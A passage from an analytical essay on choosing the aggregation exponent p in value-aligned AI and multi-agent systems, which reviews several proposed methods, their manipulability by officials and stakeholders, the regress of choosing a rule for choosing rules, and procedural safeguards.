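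These plots create a problem because drawing them requires computing the consensus at every p, which lets the decision-maker see what each choice would produce. For the five stakeholders with grades of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, an official who wants value B to rank first can choose p = 3, and one who wants value A can choose p = 4. Both can call their choice a moderate compromise. In the European data, with countries weighted by population, a supporter of same-sex parenthood would choose p = 1 and an opponent p = 2. Abia Alonso and colleagues accurately call p a "policy lever", but policymakers usually use such levers to get a particular result.

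This can happen in good faith. An official who sincerely thinks the result at p = 2 is wrong will probably find the arguments for p = 1 more convincing. Philosophers also revise principles when their consequences seem unacceptable, but they don't usually do so on behalf of a whole city, using the same case the city has to decide.

### Asking the stakeholders

Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, let stakeholders influence the parameter p. They give the example of Charlie, a utilitarian who wants a new metro station near his house. If the city builds its stations where most people live, Charlie doesn't get his station, but the decision still matches his principles. Bob, another resident, wants egalitarian decisions about the hospital and utilitarian ones about the metro. Existing methods don't collect either resident's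 preferences about how decisions are made.

Their method, Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation, has four steps:

1. Each stakeholder supplies a value system and a grade from 0 to 1 for how strongly they prefer egalitarianism to utilitarianism.
2. The software merges these grades with the usual distance formula, first at p = 1, then at 1.1, 1.2 and so on. It stops when another step makes a difference of less than 0.005.
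3. It averages all the merged grades from step 2 and selects the p whose merged grade is closest to that average.
4. It uses this p to merge the stakeholders' judgements and priorities.

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested the method on 23 countries in the 2016 European Social Survey. They used two values, tradition and hedonism, and one action, an EU-wide social benefit scheme. The method selected p = 2.5. They compared its consensus with those of the sum rule, the worst-off rule (approximated by p = 10), the transition point of 2.2, and a method that combines several exponents at once. Each country "voted" for whichever consensus was closest to its own value system:

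| Method | Priority of tradition | Scheme, under tradition | Scheme, under hedonism | First-choice votes | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (p = 2.5) | 0.36 | -0.03 | 0.01 | 10 | 76 |
| Transition point (p = 2.2) | 0.35 | -0.03 | 0.01 | 7 | 70 |
| Sum rule | 0.35 | 0.00 | -0.03 | 4 | 27 |
| Worst-off rule | 0.37 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 18 |
| Several exponents at once | 0.37 | -0.05 | 0.01 | 1 | 39 |

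The new method won, but the five results are nearly identical. The top two differ by 0.01 in one entry, and all five are close to neutral on the benefit scheme. When individual respondents voted instead of countries, the new method got 58% of first choices and the transition point got 28%. But on a separate measure of distance, the median country was further from the new method's consensus (0.114) than from the transition point's (0.062).

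Trevorrow and Ajmeri also tested the methods on eight sets of invented preferences about principles. The transition point won seven of these tests, by 15 first-choice votes to 4 when everyone leaned utilitarian and by 11 to 6 when everyone leaned egalitarian. The new method won only the eighth, where all five methods scored exactly as they had with the real data, so that win adds little evidence.

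These votes all measure how close a consensus is to people's value systems, not whether it follows the principle they wanted, so they don't test what the method is for. Charlie would count as dissatisfied with the metro decision, although he approves of the way the city made it. Counting first choices also tests for majority support, which a supporter of the worst-off rule has no reason to accept as the standard.

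The survey didn't ask about merging rules either. Trevorrow and Ajmeri instead used a question about whether a fair society needs small differences in living standards, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian. They acknowledge that the question wasn't designed for this. Someone could want smaller income gaps and still think the majority should decide how much tradition matters.

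Even with a better question, the answers would still have to be turned into an exponent. Of the Austrians who took a side on living standards, 88% agreed, but it isn't obvious which p that implies. Step 3, taken literally, doesn't settle this, because it selects p from how the merged grade changes as p rises, not from whether the grade is high or low. If every stakeholder switched sides, so that a grade of 0.9 became 0.1, the step would select the same p. If everyone gave egalitarianism 0.9, the merged grade would be 0.9 at every exponent, the search would stop at once, and p would be about 1, the utilitarian setting. The software may handle these cases better than the description of step 3 suggests.

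The method also relies on honest answers. Trevorrow and Ajmeri assume that people answer as if behind a veil of ignorance, and they note that someone in a minority might otherwise pretend to be more egalitarian. If the five stakeholders know one another's grades and want the consensus as close as possible to their own, the three at 0.2 and 0.3 will ask for p = 1, the one at 0.4 for about 1.8, and the one at 0.9 for infinity. The median request is p = 1, which gives a consensus of 0.30. A direct vote on the grade would have given the same result, so asking about principles would have added nothing.

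False answers are a fairly mild form of manipulation. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum notes that people could even try to change who makes up the society, for example through fertility policy. Baum suggests using ethics to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and governance to enforce the distinction.

### Every stakeholder's own p at once

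Salas-Molina and colleagues designed their method of mixing exponents partly so that each stakeholder could choose a principle. Nobody's principle has to give way to a single compromise value of p. If $n_p$ stakeholders choose exponent p, the software can look for the consensus c that minimises

$$\sum_{p} n_p \, \frac{U_p(c)}{m_p}$$

where $U_p(c)$ is the combined distance at exponent p and $m_p$ is the smallest value it can reach. Dividing by $m_p$ is their way of stopping the sum rule from swamping the others. Their published version of this correction leaves out $n_p$, though, so a principle with one supporter counts as much as a principle with a hundred.

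Including the numbers of supporters fixes that problem, but the designer still has to decide whether to divide by $m_p$. For the five stakeholders, the results are:

| Supporters of the sum rule | Supporters of the worst-off rule | Consensus without dividing | Consensus with dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

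When two stakeholders support the sum rule and three support the worst-off rule, the division determines whether A or B ranks first. Each stakeholder has chosen a principle, but a technical setting that none of them chose decides the outcome. The method also adds the principles together, which applies a sum rule to the principles themselves and needs its own defence.

### A panel, a legislature or a regulator

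Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a town without the money for surveys could ask a citizen panel to draft a shared value system. They write that, compared with calculation, deliberation encourages people to compromise voluntarily, but it takes longer, depends on recruiting participants, and can give different results from the same starting views. Group discussion may also push people towards conformity or extreme views. One partial remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and revise their answers in between.

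A panel that only had to choose p would have a much smaller job. Its members could discuss what exchange rate to set between near and distant stakeholders. They could also hear from a wheelchair user and a thrifty taxpayer before deciding, which no survey in this literature has arranged. However, the panel would lack authority. A few dozen residents can make a well-informed recommendation, but their neighbours haven't agreed to be bound by it.

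A legislature has the authority to set the exponent and can debate it in public. But it usually decides by majority, and a majority that expects to win under the sum rule has little reason to choose anything else. A regulator is further from party politics and could set one exponent for many projects. The British Treasury similarly publishes a standard discount rate for comparing present and future costs and benefits. This stops departments from adjusting the rate to favour their own projects, but few voters know it exists.

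*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that in high-stakes settings the merging rule may need participatory or institutional justification, and that designers shouldn't choose it only because it predicts well. This seems right, and the two kinds of justification can be combined. For example, a panel could recommend an exponent, and the legislature could adopt it or explain why not.

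Some decisions shouldn't go to any of these bodies. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; the 2020 paper is by Seth Baum) gives the example of someone who objects to nudity and wants their own phone to block it. Merging that person's views with everyone else's would violate their autonomy, whatever the exponent.

### A rule for choosing the rule

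Whoever consults more than one person about p has to combine the answers, and this requires another rule. Suppose five panel members favour exponents of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the city will use the result to merge the grades of the five stakeholders:

| How the panel combines its answers | Resulting p | Value ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | B |
| Mean | 3.4 | A |
| Midpoint of the extremes | 5.5 | A |
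| Mean of 1/p, converted back to p | 1.7 | B |

The last row is there because p has no natural scale. Averaging 1/p is as reasonable as averaging p, and it still works if somebody answers "infinity". The median avoids the choice of scale because it gives the same result on both. But the median is the sum rule applied to the panel's answers, so a panel member who favours the worst-off rule can object to it for the same reasons as before. If the panel votes on how to combine its answers, it needs a rule for that vote too, and so on without end.

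*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* helps explain why voting doesn't settle the choice of p. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish value aggregation, which combines moral considerations such as welfare and fairness into one evaluation, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. Uncertainty aggregation weighs rival moral theories, or possible facts, by how likely each is to be correct. A dispute about p can involve all of these, since people may disagree about p, each of them may be unsure, and choosing p means judging how one person's loss compares with another's gain, but a vote deals only with the disagreement between people.

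Baum and Slavkovik give the example of software that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. Removing it has one consideration in its favour and keeping it has two. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, the software may only keep the photograph. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, the software may do neither. Someone has to choose between these standards before consulting the public, and Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation only moves the moral choice elsewhere, often where it is hard to see.

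They present this as a disagreement with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, is well placed to deal with conflicting feedback. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because social choice theory can show what each rule does, which helps anyone who has to choose one, even if the theory can't settle which to choose.

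### Ways out of the regress

One proposal is to average over many rules instead of choosing one, as Trevorrow and Ajmeri do in steps 2 and 3. They admit that this isn't completely unbiased, since stopping the search earlier favours lower exponents. Any such average has the same problem, because it depends on which exponents are included. For the five stakeholders, averaging the consensuses at p = 1, 2, 3, 4 and infinity gives 0.46 and ranks B first. Averaging them at every whole number from 1 to 100 gives more than 0.5 and ranks A first, because most of those exponents are high, so whoever chooses the exponents can decide the outcome. Weighting each exponent by the probability that it is morally correct would avoid an arbitrary list, but somebody would have to supply the probabilities.

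People could also choose p behind a veil of ignorance. A city can come close to this by settling p before it surveys anyone, though residents with unusual views generally know their views are unusual. A veil removes one source of bias, but it doesn't produce agreement. Harsanyi and Rawls both imagined one and came to opposite conclusions, and seven of the student groups in Warsaw couldn't agree on a principle. People who disagree behind a veil still need a rule for combining their answers.

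Another approach is to look for a rule that would choose itself. People who care about the outcome will prefer whichever rule gives them a better one, so a group can use a voting rule to choose between voting rules. A rule that selects a different rule fails by its own standard. Koray (2000) proved in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* that, among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only dictatorships always choose themselves. A dictatorship follows one person's ranking whatever the others want.

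Koray's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. For rules that use distances, the test has the opposite problem, because every exponent passes. Suppose the five stakeholders judge each rule by how far its consensus would be from their own grade. The total distance is 0.80 for the sum rule's consensus and 1.35 for the worst-off rule's, so the sum rule selects itself. The largest distance is 0.60 for the sum rule's consensus and 0.35 for the worst-off rule's, so the worst-off rule also selects itself. At every p, a rule's consensus by definition minimizes that rule's own measure, so self-selection can't help anyone choose between exponents.

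Koray and Slinko's *Self-selective social choice functions* adds a constitution that excludes inefficient rules before the group chooses among the rest. Each remaining rule is then compared with fewer alternatives, but the group must already have accepted the constitution.

Real institutions generally stop the regress with a decision that the process itself didn't produce. Baum notes that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Another of Baum's examples is the Connecticut Compromise of 1787, which gave every US state two senators regardless of population, to protect the small states. This merging rule deliberately favours a minority, and delegates settled it by bargaining, knowing which states would benefit. A constitutional decision about p could work the same way. It would end the argument in practice if people accepted the body that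 made it, but it wouldn't show that the chosen p was correct. It could also outlast the reasons for it, because constitutions are hard to change.

Baum concludes that letting society decide reduces how much designers impose their own views but does not eliminate it. The reduction still has some value. Both a designer who sets up an open procedure for choosing p and one who quietly picks its value make a moral choice, but the first imposes less.

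### Safeguards and what they cost

Whoever sets p should do so before seeing the results. This is the most direct way to prevent them from choosing an exponent for its outcome, and it is easy to administer. It works best when one exponent covers a long series of decisions, because officials can't easily predict whom it will favour. But Bob could then no longer use separate principles for the hospital and the metro. The city might also commit itself to an exponent that turns out to be useless, as Súdwest-Fryslân would have done with either the sum rule or the worst-off rule. Testing the candidate exponents on invented data first would reveal some of these failures.

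Committing to p early also conflicts with Baum and Slavkovik's demand that such systems stay open to challenge and revision. A city could reconcile the two by letting a successful challenge change p only for later decisions, but the residents who brought the challenge would still have to live with the decision they objected to.

After the decision is made, the city should publish the results that the other exponents would have produced. McKinlay and colleagues observe that different merging methods may benefit different stakeholders, and suggest modelling these effects explicitly. This takes little extra computation, since the guidelines by Lera-Leri and colleagues already require computing these results. It is harder politically, because every losing group will learn which exponent would have made it win.

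Publication can also expose individuals. If a committee of five reports a worst-off consensus of 0.55 and a largest distance of 0.35, anyone can work out that the extreme grades were 0.20 and 0.90, and colleagues may guess whose they were. Small groups may have to publish only which decisions would change.

The software should also flag any norm that is aligned at some exponents and misaligned at others, and leave the decision on that norm to people. In the European data, it would not flag a norm permitting divorce, but under population weights it would flag one permitting same-sex parenthood. The city would then need to debate p only when the choice of exponent changes the decision.

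Flagging takes time, and somebody has to choose the range of exponents to check. A range from 1 to infinity might flag so many norms that the software would be of little use. A range from 2 to 3 would have missed the change in the same-sex parenthood norm, which is misaligned at both exponents. The city also needs a default while people deliberate. If existing law stays in force, a couple who can't adopt today will keep waiting, and a long enough delay will have the same effect on them as a refusal.
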